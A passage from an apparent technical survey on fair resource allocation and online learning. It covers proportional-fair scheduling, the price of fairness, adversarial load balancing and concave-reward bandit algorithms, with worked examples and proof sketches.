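In slot 3, A could have received four times as much data as B, but serving A would have left the product at 1.65. The product falls in slots where neither user has a ratio above about 2, and the averages eventually fluctuate around their best values.

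If the four combinations of rates are equally likely and the window is long, A averages 3.5 and B 0.875. Taking turns would give them 3 and 0.75, and always choosing the higher rate would give them 6 and 0. Both users gain a sixth over taking turns because the station tends to serve each user when their reception is good. With constant rates this gain disappears, because the user with the highest ratio is then the one with the smallest recent share of the slots, and the users take turns. This matches the equal split of pulls that Nash welfare gives for arms with known means.

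*Asymptotic Properties of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms* (2003) shows that, as the window gets longer, the averages follow the solution of a differential equation. If the random variation in reception follows a fixed pattern, the equation has a single equilibrium, which maximises the sum of logarithms. For other exponents p below 1, the corresponding rule serves the user with the highest R_k·A_k^(p−1). Later bandit policies replace the known rates with estimates.

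The scheduler went into commercial use in CDMA2000 1xEV-DO, a mobile data standard based on Qualcomm's system, and became common in other standards. Wide use shows that the rule is practical, but it is weak evidence that users find the result fair. The convergence result assumes that every user always has data waiting. *Instability of the Proportional Fair Scheduling Algorithm for HDR* (2004) shows that when data arrive over time, the rule can fail to keep every queue bounded even where this is possible. The ratio does not depend on how much data is waiting, so the rule may neglect a growing queue.

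### The price of fairness

Air traffic control gave Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), a reason to measure what fairness costs. Researchers had designed many schedules that would reduce the total cost of flight delays, but most remained unused, apparently because some airlines would have lost out. An efficient plan that the parties reject saves nothing, so a fair plan may be worth a somewhat smaller total. The price of fairness is the fraction of the largest possible total that the fair solution gives up:

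price = (largest total − total under the fair solution) / largest total.

Their main theorem assumes that the set of achievable reward vectors is convex and compact, and that the most each recipient could get if nobody else mattered is the same for all recipients. With n recipients, the price of fairness is then at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min.

The argument for proportional fairness is short if we scale every best outcome to 1 and treat the largest total, S, as a whole number:

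1. Let x be the fair solution. Kelly's test implies that y_1/x_1 + … + y_n/x_n ≤ n for every achievable y. Each recipient could have had 1, so each x_i is at least 1/n.
2. A total of S is possible only if there are S recipients whose values of 1/x_i add up to at most n. Their fair rewards then add up to at least S²/n.
3. The other n − S recipients get at least 1/n each, so the fair total is at least (S² + n − S)/n.
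4. Dividing by S gives the fraction kept, (S + n/S − 1)/n. It is smallest at S = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n.

Some problem reaches this bound exactly when √n is a whole number. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) closes the gap for every other n:

| Recipients | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, exact worst case | Max-min, exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
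| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30% | 44.4% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 81% | 96.1% |

The network with one long and two short connections is the worst case for three recipients under both criteria. Its total falls from 2 to 1.67 under proportional fairness and to 1.5 under max-min.

The table's worst case of 11.1% for two recipients does not apply to the two workers with means of 0.8 and 0.4, where max-min gives up one third of their largest combined total. The example meets the first assumption, because the platform can divide the jobs in any proportion, but it fails the second, because A's best outcome is 240 and B's is 120.

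When best outcomes differ, Bertsimas and colleagues measure each reward as a fraction of the recipient's best outcome and apply max-min to these fractions. Both workers get half of their best, with totals of 120 and 60, and the price is 25%. Nash welfare gives the same division. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives exact worst-case formulas, which also come to 25% for both criteria when one best outcome is twice the other. The 2011 bound for unequal outcomes happens to equal one third here, but it also concerns the scaled version of max-min, for which it is too loose.

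So the loss of one third comes from equalising the raw totals, which these theorems do not cover. Equalising them loses 97.5% of the largest total in the earlier case where B's mean is only 0.01. With two workers, Nash welfare never loses more than half of the largest total, because it splits the jobs equally and the better worker always gets half of them.

If the two workers had equal best outcomes, their means would also be equal, so every division would give the same total and the price of fairness would be zero. The worst cases in the table are more relevant when one pull rewards several people. In the earlier example with ten people and two arms, everyone's best outcome is T, and the price of fairness is about 13% under Nash welfare and 17% under max-min. The worst cases for ten recipients are much higher, at about 47% and 67% respectively.

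The convexity assumption also matters. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a decision maker who can either give everything to one of two people, for a payoff of 1, or split it so that both get a tiny amount ε. The split is the fair choice, and the price of fairness is 1 − 2ε. When the choice is repeated, the decision maker can avoid this loss by favouring each person half the time.

For the same reason, it helps to judge fairness over the whole horizon. Si Salem and colleagues argue that this reduces the total less than requiring fairness in every slot. In the base station example, suppose the station could divide each slot between the two users. Proportional fairness within each slot would split every slot equally and lose 37.5% of the largest possible total, compared with 27% for proportional fairness over the long run.

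Studies of particular systems have found a modest price of fairness. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites work by Dickerson and colleagues, who found a small price of fairness in the standard model of kidney exchange, and by Hasankhani and Khademi, who found that proportional fairness has a lower price than max-min in the US heart transplant system. Calculating these figures requires measuring rewards in a common unit, such as years of life, and treating each unit as equally valuable whoever receives it. People who favour a fairness objective usually reject the second assumption.

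### Choosing an exponent, or a few

The price of fairness compares two exponents with the sum but does not determine which exponent to use. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, treat designing the "right" objective as a separate problem. One way to avoid choosing an objective is to find a single solution that does reasonably well under all of them.

For rewards, averaging solutions gives a crude guarantee. The 2011 paper notes that the average of the sum-maximising, proportionally fair and max-min solutions is within a factor of 3 of the best value for each criterion, because everyone gets at least a third of what any one of the three would give them. Likewise, pulling k arms equally often secures at least 1/k of the best value of every power mean, because no plan can pull an arm more than k times as often. This guarantee is only 1% with a hundred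 arms. With two arms it is 50%, and for the workers with means of 0.8 and 0.4 the equal split achieves at least 75% of the best value at every exponent up to 1.

Averaging does not work for costs, since the average still contains a share of the worst plan's cost. Suppose 1,090 identical jobs go to 100 machines, one of which needs a minute per job while the other 99 need ten. Giving every job to the fast machine minimises the total load at 1,090 minutes, but the largest load is then also 1,090. Giving the fast machine 100 jobs and each slow one 10 reduces the largest load to 100 but raises the total to 10,000. Under any single plan, either the total load or the largest load is at least about 5.5 times its minimum. Gupta, Moondra and Singh show in *Balancing Notions of Equity* (2023) that this factor can grow like the square root of the number of machines.

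Other problems do have one good solution for all norms. When the norm is taken over the times at which jobs finish, the same paper shows that some schedule is within a factor of 4 of the best for every norm that treats the jobs symmetrically. We can build one in stages that last 1, 2, 4, 8 units of time and so on, using in each stage the plan that finishes the most jobs. If any schedule finishes j jobs by time t, this one finishes at least j by time 4t. Computing such a schedule quickly is harder, and the paper's fast algorithm guarantees a factor of 8.

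When no single solution is good enough for every objective, the decision maker can keep a portfolio, a small set of solutions that includes a near-optimal one for each objective. In the machine example, for every L^p norm with p at least 1, one of the two extreme plans comes within about 34% of the best value. Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025), in *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, prove that for N recipients, a portfolio with order log N / ε solutions is always enough to come within a factor of 1 + ε of the best value of each of these norms, if one can minimise each norm exactly.

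A small set of solutions is enough for L^p norms because nearby exponents give similar values. If p is less than q, the two norms of the same vector differ by a factor of at most N^(1/p − 1/q), so when p and q are close, the best solution for one is nearly the best for the other. With 100 recipients and a tolerance of 10%, 25 solutions are enough. Larger families of objectives can need far more. The 2023 paper shows that for ordered norms, which sort the costs and give the larger ones more weight, the number of solutions must for some problems grow almost as fast as a power of the number of recipients.

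These portfolio theorems apply to costs and to exponents of at least 1. For rewards, the argument from nearby exponents fails near p = 0, because a single zero reward makes the geometric mean zero.

The 2025 paper applies portfolios to placing pharmacies in the United States, where profitable branches would subsidise those in underserved areas. A planner can compare a few maps of proposed locations and see how far each group would travel. Choosing a map still requires a judgement about fairness, but people can probably make that judgement more easily by comparing distances than by choosing a value of p.

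## 2009 to 2025: balancing totals against an adversary

A platform that assigns jobs, or a program that spreads work over computers, often can't measure the value of a choice until after making it, whereas a base station has each user's rate beforehand. Past results may also be a poor guide, since demand for one worker's trade can collapse halfway through the year. The most cautious approach assumes nothing about how rewards or costs change over time. An imagined adversary who knows the learner's rule chooses them, so any guarantee holds for every possible sequence.

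In 2009, Even-Dar and colleagues showed that a learner can balance costs under these conditions almost as well as the best fixed mix, the division of work that would have done best if used in every round. Raising the smallest of several rewards is much harder, although it looks like the mirror image of this problem.

### Balancing loads

In their model, the learner divides one job among k machines in each round. The adversary then reveals the load, between 0 and 1, that the whole job would have put on each machine, so the learner has full feedback. Each machine's total grows by this load times its share of the job. The learner's final loss is a norm of the vector of totals, such as the largest total. If jobs are indivisible, the learner can assign each one to a random machine, using the shares as probabilities. This adds at most order √(log k / T) to the regret per round.

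The best fixed mix can be much better than any single machine. If every job would put a load of 2 on machine 1 or 1 on machine 2 (ignoring the scale), always using machine 2 gives it a load of T, while shares of 1/3 and 2/3 leave each machine with 2T/3. As before, the shares that minimise the largest load are proportional to 1/L_i, where L_i is now the load that all the jobs together would put on machine i. The largest load is then

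1 / (1/L_1 + … + 1/L_k).

### The proof by approachability

The proof relies on a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956 about repeated games with vector payoffs. The player wants the average payoff to approach a target set whatever the opponent does. Blackwell showed that the player can approach a closed convex set without knowing the probabilities of the opponent's next move if knowing them would always let the player respond with an expected payoff inside the set.

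Even-Dar and colleagues apply the theorem as follows:

1. In each round, record 2k numbers: the load each machine took on, and the load the whole job would have put on it. Average these records over the rounds.
2. Let the target set contain every record in which the cost of the actual loads is no higher than the cost of the best fixed mix. Reaching the set means having no regret.
3. Show that the set is convex. For a norm with p above 1, the cost is a convex function of the actual loads, and the best fixed mix's cost is a concave function of the loads the whole jobs would have caused. If two records meet the condition in step 2, their average therefore meets it too.
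4. Solve the easier game. A learner who knows the expected loads can use the best fixed mix for them.
5. Follow Blackwell's strategy: find the point of the target set nearest to the current average, and choose a mix that pushes the average towards it whatever the adversary does.

The distance to the set shrinks like √(k/T), and so does the regret per round.

Concavity in step 3 means that if we cut the horizon into pieces and use the best fixed mix for each piece, the total cost is no higher than with the best fixed mix for the whole horizon. A learner who does nearly as well as the best mix in every piece therefore does nearly as well as the best fixed mix for the whole horizon.

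Finding the nearest point in step 5 to within an error of ε seems to take time that grows like (1/ε)^k, which makes the strategy impractical for more than a few machines.

### A simple rule for the largest load

For the largest load, Even-Dar and colleagues give a rule that needs almost no computation. With two machines, their DIFF algorithm starts with equal shares. After each round it changes machine 1's share by

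(load just added to machine 2 − load just added to machine 1) / √T,

and machine 2 gets the rest. Machine 1's share is therefore always 1/2 plus the current difference between the total loads, divided by √T. Since a share cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, the two totals never differ by more than √T/2.

Nearly equal totals are not enough, because both could be too high. The rest of the proof uses the slow change in the shares. It groups rounds in which machine 1's share was nearly the same. After some small adjustments, the two machines gain equal loads within each group, which is what the best fixed mix for that group would achieve. DIFF is therefore close to optimal in each group and, by concavity, overall.

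Suppose T = 10,000 and every job would put a load of 1 on machine 1 or 1/2 on machine 2. Machine 1's share falls from 0.50 to about 0.37 in the first 100 rounds and then settles at 1/3. Its total load is about 3,344, compared with 3,333 under the best fixed mix. The proved guarantee is much weaker, limiting the summed regret to 241√T. This limit exceeds T until T is about 58,000, so it is informative mainly about how fast regret can grow.

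For more machines, the MULTI algorithm arranges copies of DIFF in a tree. It splits the machines in half, uses DIFF to divide the work between the halves, and repeats this within each half. Each level of the tree adds regret of order 1/√T per round, for a total of order log k/√T with k machines. Ignoring constants, the regret for 1,024 machines is 10/√T, compared with 32/√T for the approachability strategy.

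### Costs with an exponent below 1

Even-Dar and colleagues also proved that regret per round does not vanish for L^p costs with p below 1. These costs are lower when work is concentrated, so the best fixed mix puts all the work on one machine, and the learner has to guess which one.

In the proof, two machines start with the same small load per job. Suppose p = 1/2, so the objective depends on the sum of the square roots of the loads. If the learner has given each machine at least a third of the work, the adversary stops. The sum is then at least √(1/3) + √(2/3) ≈ 1.39 times what it would have been with one machine. If one machine has more than two thirds, the adversary continues for the same number of rounds and gives that machine a large load per job. Staying with it adds a large load, and switching leaves loads on both machines, so the sum is again at least 39% higher than with one machine.

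This is no great loss for fairness, since exponents below 1 violate the transfer principle for costs.

### The worst-off arm

For rewards, exponents below 1 favor fairness. A simple example shows that a learner cannot achieve the max-min objective against an adversary. Two arms each give a reward of 1 in every one of the first T/2 rounds. In the second half, either only arm 1 gives rewards or only arm 2 does.

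If both arms pay in the first half and only arm 1 pays in the second, the best fixed mix gives arm 1 a third of the pulls, and both arms end with T/3. The learner does not know in the first half which arm will stop paying. One of the arms gets at most half of the pulls in that period, so its total is at most T/4. If that arm then stops paying, the learner cannot raise its total later. The shortfall is therefore at least T/12, or about 0.083 per round, for any horizon and even with full feedback.

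If the same numbers are costs, the learner can do better than the benchmark. It splits the first half of the jobs equally, giving each machine a load of T/4, and then sends every job to the machine whose cost has dropped to zero. Its largest load is T/4, compared with T/3 for the best fixed mix.

If the arms' total available rewards are R_1 and R_2, the best fixed mix achieves a minimum cumulative reward of R_1·R_2/(R_1 + R_2), the same formula as for the largest load. The contrast arises because this formula is concave, so the best values for separate pieces can add up to less than the best value for the whole. In the example, the best mixes for the two halves achieve T/4 and 0, while the best mix for the whole sequence achieves T/3. Matching the best mix in every piece is therefore enough when the formula measures a load, but not when it measures a reward. Blackwell's theorem no longer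 applies because the target set is not convex.

In a variation of the example, k arms all give a reward of 1 per pull for a short initial period, after which the arm with the smallest total stops giving rewards and the others continue. That arm has at most 1/k of the rewards from the initial period. The best fixed mix would have given it almost all the pulls, because the other arms have plenty of time to catch up. No learner can therefore guarantee much more than 1/k of the benchmark, which an equal split achieves without any feedback.

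Less extreme exponents can be easier. When the arms are the recipients and p is between 0 and 1, the value of the best fixed mix is an L^s norm of the arms' available rewards, with s = p/(1 − p). This norm is convex if s is at least 1, or equivalently if p is at least 1/2. The target set is then convex, so Blackwell's theorem gives vanishing regret for rewards too. At p = 0, the equal split is always the best fixed mix, so a learner that uses it has zero regret.

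The closest published counterpart to the two-arm example appears to be a proof by Si Salem and colleagues, which also has two phases and two possible continuations. In one version, an allocation x between −1 and 1 gives two recipients 1 + x and 2 − x in each round of the first half. In each round of the second half, regardless of x, either both recipients get 1, or the first gets 2 and the second gets nothing. With hindsight, a fixed x of 1/2 in the first case or −1/2 in the second gives both recipients an average of 1.25. A learner must choose its first-half allocations before knowing which case will follow, so in at least one of them the worse-off recipient averages at most 1.

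Their theorem covers every exponent below 1, including Nash welfare. In this example, the best fixed allocation achieves a product of averages of 1.56, while the learner achieves at most 1.50 in one of the two cases. This is consistent with the positive results for p = 0 and for p of at least 1/2, because in those settings an arm gains only when the learner pulls it, whereas Si Salem and colleagues also allow rewards that the learner cannot influence.

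### When one choice affects everyone

Handling costs also becomes harder when a single choice can load several machines. In *Online Learning with Vector Costs and Bandits with Knapsacks*, Kesselheim and Singla (2020) give each action a vector of costs and again compare the learner with the best fixed mix of actions. They prove that no learner can always come close to that mix's performance.

When there are 1,024 machines and the cost is the largest total load on any of them, their adversary uses ten phases of L rounds each. In every phase, each action puts a load of 1 per round on either the top or the bottom half of the machines still active. After the phase, a coin toss retires one of the halves for good. There is an action for every sequence of ten choices, so one of them always loads the half about to retire and gives no machine a total above L. The learner cannot predict the coin, so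 the machine that survives all ten phases gets an expected load of L/2 in each, or 5L altogether.

For m machines, no algorithm can guarantee a ratio of smaller order than min(p, log m), and Kesselheim and Singla also give an algorithm that achieves this order. It reduces each action's cost vector to one number by weighting the load it adds to each machine according to how much that machine already carries. Any standard learning algorithm can then minimise the weighted cost, even under bandit feedback.

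The weights have to change smoothly. Suppose one action adds slightly less than 1 to the load on each of m machines, and another adds 1 to a single machine drawn at random. A learner that considers only the immediate increase in the largest load chooses the first action, although the second would eventually make the largest load about m times smaller. For the largest load, Kesselheim and Singla use weights that grow exponentially with a machine's current load. *Online and Bandit Algorithms Beyond ℓ_p Norms* (2022) extends the approach to more general norms.

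Vaze and Mishra (2026), in *Multi-Objective min-max Online Convex Optimization*, consider a learner who wants to limit the largest of several total losses, such as one classifier's errors on different demographic groups. They adapt the construction of Si Salem and colleagues to show that regret against an adversary grows in proportion to T. They explain that the guarantee for MULTI does not carry over because the machines in that model divide each job, while every action here affects all the groups in full.

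A learner that minimises the larger group's loss in each round can do worse overall than a single fixed action, even if it knows the losses one round ahead. In an example by Vaze and Mishra, two patterns of losses alternate, and this learner leaves one group with an average loss of 0.9. A single fixed action would have kept both groups' averages at or below 0.6.

### Guaranteeing a fraction of the best value

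If regret cannot vanish, a learner can still aim for a fixed fraction of the benchmark. *Regularized Online Allocation Problems* (2020) takes this approach to revenue combined with a max-min term, because regret there also grows in proportion to T. Sinha, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *No-regret Algorithms for Fair Resource Allocation*, do the same for α-fair totals, with no restriction on the adversary. For p between 0 and 1, they prove that the sum of the p-th powers of the recipients' totals comes within a factor of p^(−p) of the best fixed allocation, apart from a term that grows more slowly. This factor is at most about 1.445.

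Like the base station's scheduler, the policy weights each recipient's next reward by a power of past rewards, in this case the current total raised to the power p − 1. The following short argument derives the factor, leaving out the slower-growing terms. Let R_i be recipient i's final total under the policy and B_i the total under the best fixed allocation.

1. One more unit for a recipient with total R raises R^p/p by about R^(p−1), which is exactly the weight. The policy's weighted rewards therefore add up to about (1/p)·ΣR_i^p.
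2. A standard learning algorithm makes this sum at least as large as the fixed allocation's weighted rewards. The weights only fall as totals grow, so the latter are at least ΣR_i^(p−1)·B_i.
3. The function x^p is concave and lies below its tangent at R_i. At the point x = p·B_i, this gives (p·B_i)^p ≤ (1 − p)·R_i^p + p²·R_i^(p−1)·B_i.
4. Adding this up over the recipients and using steps 1 and 2 gives p^p·ΣB_i^p ≤ ΣR_i^p.

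The factor of 1.445 makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. Converting the sums to power means requires raising both sides to the power 1/p, which makes the guaranteed fraction p. At p = 1/2, the policy guarantees 71% of the best sum of square roots but only 50% of the best power mean. At p = 0.1, the figures are 79% and 10%. If the recipients are k arms, the equal split guarantees a fraction 1/k, which is better when p is below 1/k. The policy may still do much better on sequences that are not designed to defeat it.

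### Fairness in each round or over the horizon

These difficulties arise because the objective applies to totals over the whole horizon. If the learner instead applies the fairness function to each round's rewards and adds up the results, the problem becomes ordinary online convex optimisation, in which each round's choice incurs a convex loss. Standard gradient methods then achieve total regret of order √T against any adversary, under the usual assumptions that the losses are bounded and change smoothly.

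Fairness in each round reduces the total, as in the base station example, and can rule out good allocations altogether. Si Salem and colleagues give an example in which the learner picks a number x between 0 and 3. The first recipient always gets 1 + x. The second gets 1 − x in odd rounds and 1 + x in even rounds, which averages to 1 whatever x is. Over the horizon, x = 3 is best, with averages of 4 and 1. Proportional fairness in each round excludes every x of 1 or more, because the second recipient would get zero or a negative amount in odd rounds. It selects x = 1/2, with averages of 1.5 and 1, which gives half the largest possible total.

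To keep fairness over the horizon, Si Salem and colleagues restrict the adversary. Their policy runs two gradient methods side by side. One adjusts the recipients' weights, giving more weight to those with low rewards, and the other adjusts the allocation to increase the weighted sum. Its regret per round vanishes if the rewards satisfy at least one of two conditions:

- The rewards under the best fixed allocation depart from their long-run averages by a total amount that grows more slowly than T, as with occasional spikes in internet traffic.
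- The horizon divides into short blocks that each look much like the whole, as with traffic that follows the same pattern every day.

If these departures are small enough, regret per round is of order 1/√T, and no policy can achieve a better order. The two-arm example violates both conditions because its entire second half differs from the first. The restriction is therefore reasonable for daily traffic but not for a worker whose trade disappears. The bound also weakens as p falls and, as Vaze and Mishra point out, becomes meaningless in the max-min limit.

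### Random losses

A stronger assumption is that each round's losses are drawn independently from a fixed, unknown distribution. The early rounds then resemble the later ones, and regret can vanish even for the largest total.

In 2010, Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour returned to the machines under this assumption, with full feedback, in *Learning with Global Cost in Stochastic Environments*. In their example, each job would put a load of 1 on one of two machines and nothing on the other, and a fair coin decides which. An equal split is best on average. But if the load would fall on machine 1 in 5,050 of 10,000 rounds, which is a typical deviation, the equal split leaves that machine with a load of 2,525, about 25 above the best fixed mix in hindsight. Regret of this kind grows like √T, as does the regret from sending each job to the machine with the smaller load so far.

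Their algorithm does better by correcting for earlier chance deviations. It divides the horizon into phases and starts from the mix that is best for the expected losses. If a machine's load in one phase was lower than under that phase's best mix, its share in the next phase rises to make up the difference, and vice versa. Only the last phase's deviation remains uncorrected, apart from a small error in each phase. Summed regret is of order log T · log log T if the learner knows the distribution, and log² T · log log T if it has to estimate it. Both results require the learner to know T in advance and hold only at the end of the horizon. A version that works at every point has regret of order T^(1/3).

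When one choice affects everyone, regret of order √T is the best possible. With different settings, Kesselheim and Singla's algorithm also achieves vanishing regret per round for random costs. Vaze and Mishra combine two standard methods, using Hedge to shift weight towards the groups with the highest losses so far and gradient descent to choose an action that reduces the weighted loss. The total regret is of order √(T log K) for K groups, or T^(3/4)·√(log K) if the learner sees only the losses of the action it took.

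In their simulations with synthetic data, the method had about the same regret as MULTI on the machine problem but needed less computation. On a classification task with ten groups, a simpler method that minimises the largest past loss did better, although nobody has proved a guarantee for it. The simpler method did worse when a different group became much harder to classify every 100 rounds.

The max-min objective over several recipients' totals is also learnable when rewards are random. *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* (2025) proves summed regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, even though the learner sees only the values of the items it hands out.

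## 2014 to 2022: learning to maximise a concave function of the totals

*Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks* (Agrawal and Devanur, 2014) gives a general method for learning to maximise a wide range of concave objectives, including the smallest total, from bandit feedback when each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. If workers earn only from their own jobs, the method simplifies to one score per worker, and under Nash welfare and max-min the platform doesn't have to estimate any worker's mean reward.

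### A vector from every pull

In Agrawal and Devanur's model, each pull produces a list of rewards between 0 and 1, one for each recipient, so the model covers both jobs that pay one worker and decisions that affect many people. The learner observes the whole list for the arm it pulled and nothing for the others. The goal is to maximise a known concave function f of the average reward vector. For power means, using averages instead of totals only divides the value by T.

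One of their examples is an advertiser who would like equal numbers of clicks from men and women, or from different cities. The closer the mixture is to this ideal, the better, though it is not a strict requirement. The "convex knapsacks" of the title are limits on the average vector, such as advertising budgets.

The benchmark is again the best fixed mix. With random rewards, even a policy that knows all the means and reacts to every result can't beat it. For any such policy, the fixed mix that uses each arm with the policy's expected share of pulls has the same expected average vector. Since f is concave, the policy's expected value of f is at most f of that vector, which is what the fixed mix achieves.

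Agrawal and Devanur calculate regret from the rewards that recipients actually get, so giving all the jobs to the winner of a single coin toss has high regret under max-min.

### The optimistic policy

Their main algorithm extends UCB from single rewards to vectors. If f never falls when a reward rises, each round has three steps:

1. For every arm and recipient, compute an upper estimate of the mean reward, as in UCB.
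2. Find the mix of arms that would maximise f if these estimates were correct.
3. Draw an arm from this mix and pull it.

Suppose worker A has a mean of 0.8, worker B has a mean of 0.4, and the current upper estimates are 0.9 and 0.6. At p = 1/2, the best shares are proportional to the means, so the policy gives A the next job with probability 60%. As the estimates improve, that probability rises to the correct two thirds.

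The proof resembles the one for UCB. The true means are very probably below the upper estimates, so the value the policy expects in each round is at least the best achievable value. The rewards it then collects fall short of the estimates by a summed amount of order √(kT), up to logarithms. If f changes by at most L times the change in the reward vector, the regret per round is at most of order

L · c · √(k log(kTd/δ) / T)

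with probability 1 − δ. Here d is the number of recipients, and c depends on how one measures changes in the vector. For max-min, we can measure a change by its largest entry, and both L and c are then 1. An adversary can make it impossible to come close to the best minimum, but with random rewards the regret per round vanishes at almost the same rate as in the ordinary bandit problem.

### Steep slopes near zero

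The bound requires a finite L, so f must not be arbitrarily steep anywhere. Power means can violate this. With m recipients, the slope of the p-mean in recipient i's reward is

(1/m) · (M_p / x_i)^(1−p).

For 0 ≤ p < 1, this grows without limit when x_i approaches zero and the other rewards do not. That is why mistaking a reward of 0.0001 for zero changed the geometric mean so much in the earlier example.

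Negative exponents do have a finite L, because the mean approaches zero when any one reward does. The slope is at most m^(1/|p|), which for two recipients is 2 at p = −1 but 1,024 at p = −0.1. The theorem still applies at p = −0.1, but its guarantee is useless for any moderate horizon.

The problem is often temporary. If arms are the recipients and all have positive means, the best mix for any p below 1 gives every arm a positive share, so its average reward is well above zero. Berthet and Perchet (2017), in *Fast Rates for Bandit Optimization with Upper-Confidence Frank-Wolfe*, suggest a fix for objectives that diverge at zero. The learner first samples each arm on the order of log T times to roughly estimate the best shares, then keeps every arm's share above a safe minimum. If the early ratings show that B should get well over a tenth of the jobs, reserving a tenth for B does no harm in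 the long run. Even at that minimum, B averages 0.04 per round, where the slope at p = 1/2 is only about 1.3. The fix doesn't help much if a worker's mean is close to zero.

### Weighting recipients by the gradient

The optimistic policy has to solve an optimisation problem in every round, which can be slow. Agrawal and Devanur's cheaper version uses a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. It replaces f with its slope at the current point:

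1. For each recipient, compute how fast f would rise if that recipient's average reward rose. This is the recipient's weight.
2. Score each arm by adding up the recipients' estimated rewards from it, multiplied by their weights.
3. Pull the arm with the highest score and update the averages.

If f favours balance, recipients who have received little so far get large weights. The weights turn the vector into a single number, so the learner only needs an ordinary bandit algorithm to choose the arm.

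With known means, the method's error shrinks quickly. Let g_t be the gap between the best value of f and its value after t rounds. Round t moves the average 1/t of the way towards the new reward vector. Because f is concave, the slope promises a gain of at least g_{t−1}/t. The curvature of f takes back at most β/(2t²), where β limits how fast the slope can change. So

t · g_t ≤ (t − 1) · g_{t−1} + β/(2t).

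Summed over all rounds, this gives a gap of order β log T / T. Learning the means adds a term of order √(k/T), up to logarithms, as before. The method that needs less computation therefore has nearly the same guarantee as the one that needs more, provided that β is finite. For power means with p below 1, β is not finite when all the rewards are near zero, so it again matters that the averages soon move away from zero.

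The minimum is not differentiable where two recipients are tied, and a learner that ignores this can do badly. Suppose one arm gives the first recipient 1 and the second nothing, another does the reverse, and a third gives both 0.9. A learner that always picks the best arm for whoever is behind alternates between the first two arms, and both recipients average 0.5. Always pulling the third arm would give them 0.9 each. Agrawal and Devanur therefore replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, which gives similar weights to recipients whose rewards are nearly equal, so the third arm scores highest. When they apply the same technique to the distance from a target set, they get essentially Blackwell's approachability strategy.

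### One score for each worker

When each pull pays only the arm itself, the weight of arm i is proportional to R_i^(p−1), where R_i is its total so far. The rule is to pull the arm with the largest

R_i^(p−1) · (estimated mean of arm i).

This is the base station's scheduling rule with an estimate in place of the known rate.

At p = 1/2, the score is the estimated mean divided by the square root of the total. The best division of 300 jobs between A and B was 200 and 100. Suppose the platform has assigned 30 jobs and the estimates are correct:

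| Jobs so far for A and B | Totals of A and B | Scores of A and B | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 12 and 6 | 0.231 and 0.163 | A |
| 20 and 10 | 16 and 4 | 0.200 and 0.200 | Either |
| 25 and 5 | 20 and 2 | 0.179 and 0.283 | B |

The scores are equal exactly when A has had twice as many jobs as B. This is the best division, and the rule moves the totals towards it whether A has had too many jobs or too few.

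If the platform estimates each mean by the worker's average rating, R_i/n_i, the score simplifies to R_i^p / n_i:

| Exponent | Score | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | R_i / n_i | Pulls the arm with the highest average |
| p = 1/2 | √R_i / n_i | Favours better arms, but less strongly |
| p = 0 | 1 / n_i | Pulls the arm with the fewest pulls |
| p = −1 | 1 / (R_i · n_i) | Favours arms with few pulls and low totals |
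| p → −∞ | Depends only on R_i | Pulls the arm with the lowest total |

At p = 1, a good worker with a few bad early ratings may never get another job. When p is below 1, this risk mostly disappears, because the scores of workers who get jobs fall towards zero as their job counts grow. Anyone with a positive total therefore eventually gets another job. For p between 0 and 1, the exception is a worker whose ratings have all been zero, since their score is also zero. A small bonus like UCB's would fix this.

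### Equal turns and lowest total first

At p = 0, the ratings cancel out of the score and the workers take turns, which already maximises Nash welfare.

The max-min rule looks at the ratings but doesn't estimate any means. It gives each job to the worker with the lowest total. A short argument shows that its expected smallest total is within 1 of the best possible, for any number of workers and any horizon, if all the means are positive:

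1. Only the lowest total grows in each round, and by at most 1, so no two totals ever differ by more than 1.
2. A worker's expected number of jobs is the expected total divided by μ_i. The jobs add up to T, so the expected values of R_i/μ_i also add up to T.
3. Every total is at most the smallest total plus 1. Therefore T is at most (expected smallest total + 1) · (1/μ_1 + … + 1/μ_k).
4. The best fixed mix gives every worker an expected total of T / (1/μ_1 + … + 1/μ_k), so the rule's expected smallest total is at most 1 below this.

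In the example with 300 jobs, the best fixed mix gives both workers 80, and the rule guarantees an expected minimum of at least 79. For 10,000 jobs and two workers, the general bound on summed regret is about 141, even ignoring constants and logarithms, while the bound for this rule is still 1. The rule also makes up for bad luck by giving more jobs to a worker who has had an unusually poor run of ratings.

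This makes max-min easy to achieve but doesn't make it a better goal. If one worker's mean is zero, that worker gets every job as soon as everyone else has a positive total. The platform would need some estimate of the means to notice this.

### When mistakes cost less

Exponents between 0 and 1 do require learning, but small errors in dividing the jobs lower the objective only slightly. At p = 1/2, giving A 190 jobs instead of 200 lowers the power mean of the two totals from 90 to about 89.89. Giving A 180 jobs lowers it to about 89.57, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. When the objective is the sum, each job given to B instead of A lowers it by 0.4.

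Berthet and Perchet use this to get a faster learning rate. They treat the objective as a function of each arm's share of the pulls, so randomness in the rewards doesn't affect it. Their policy follows the Frank-Wolfe rule, with a bonus for arms whose slope is uncertain. For smooth objectives, the error is of order √(k log T / T). If the objective is also curved in every direction and the best mix gives every arm a positive share, the error falls to order log² T / T. Following the best mix then means pulling every arm regularly, so the learner collects the information it needs without separate exploration.

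The bound with the faster rate grows with the number of arms k, at best as k⁵. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it beats the ordinary bound only when T exceeds k⁹, which is 512 rounds for two arms and a billion for ten. The lower bound grows only as k², so the true dependence on k may be much weaker.

### Weights by rank

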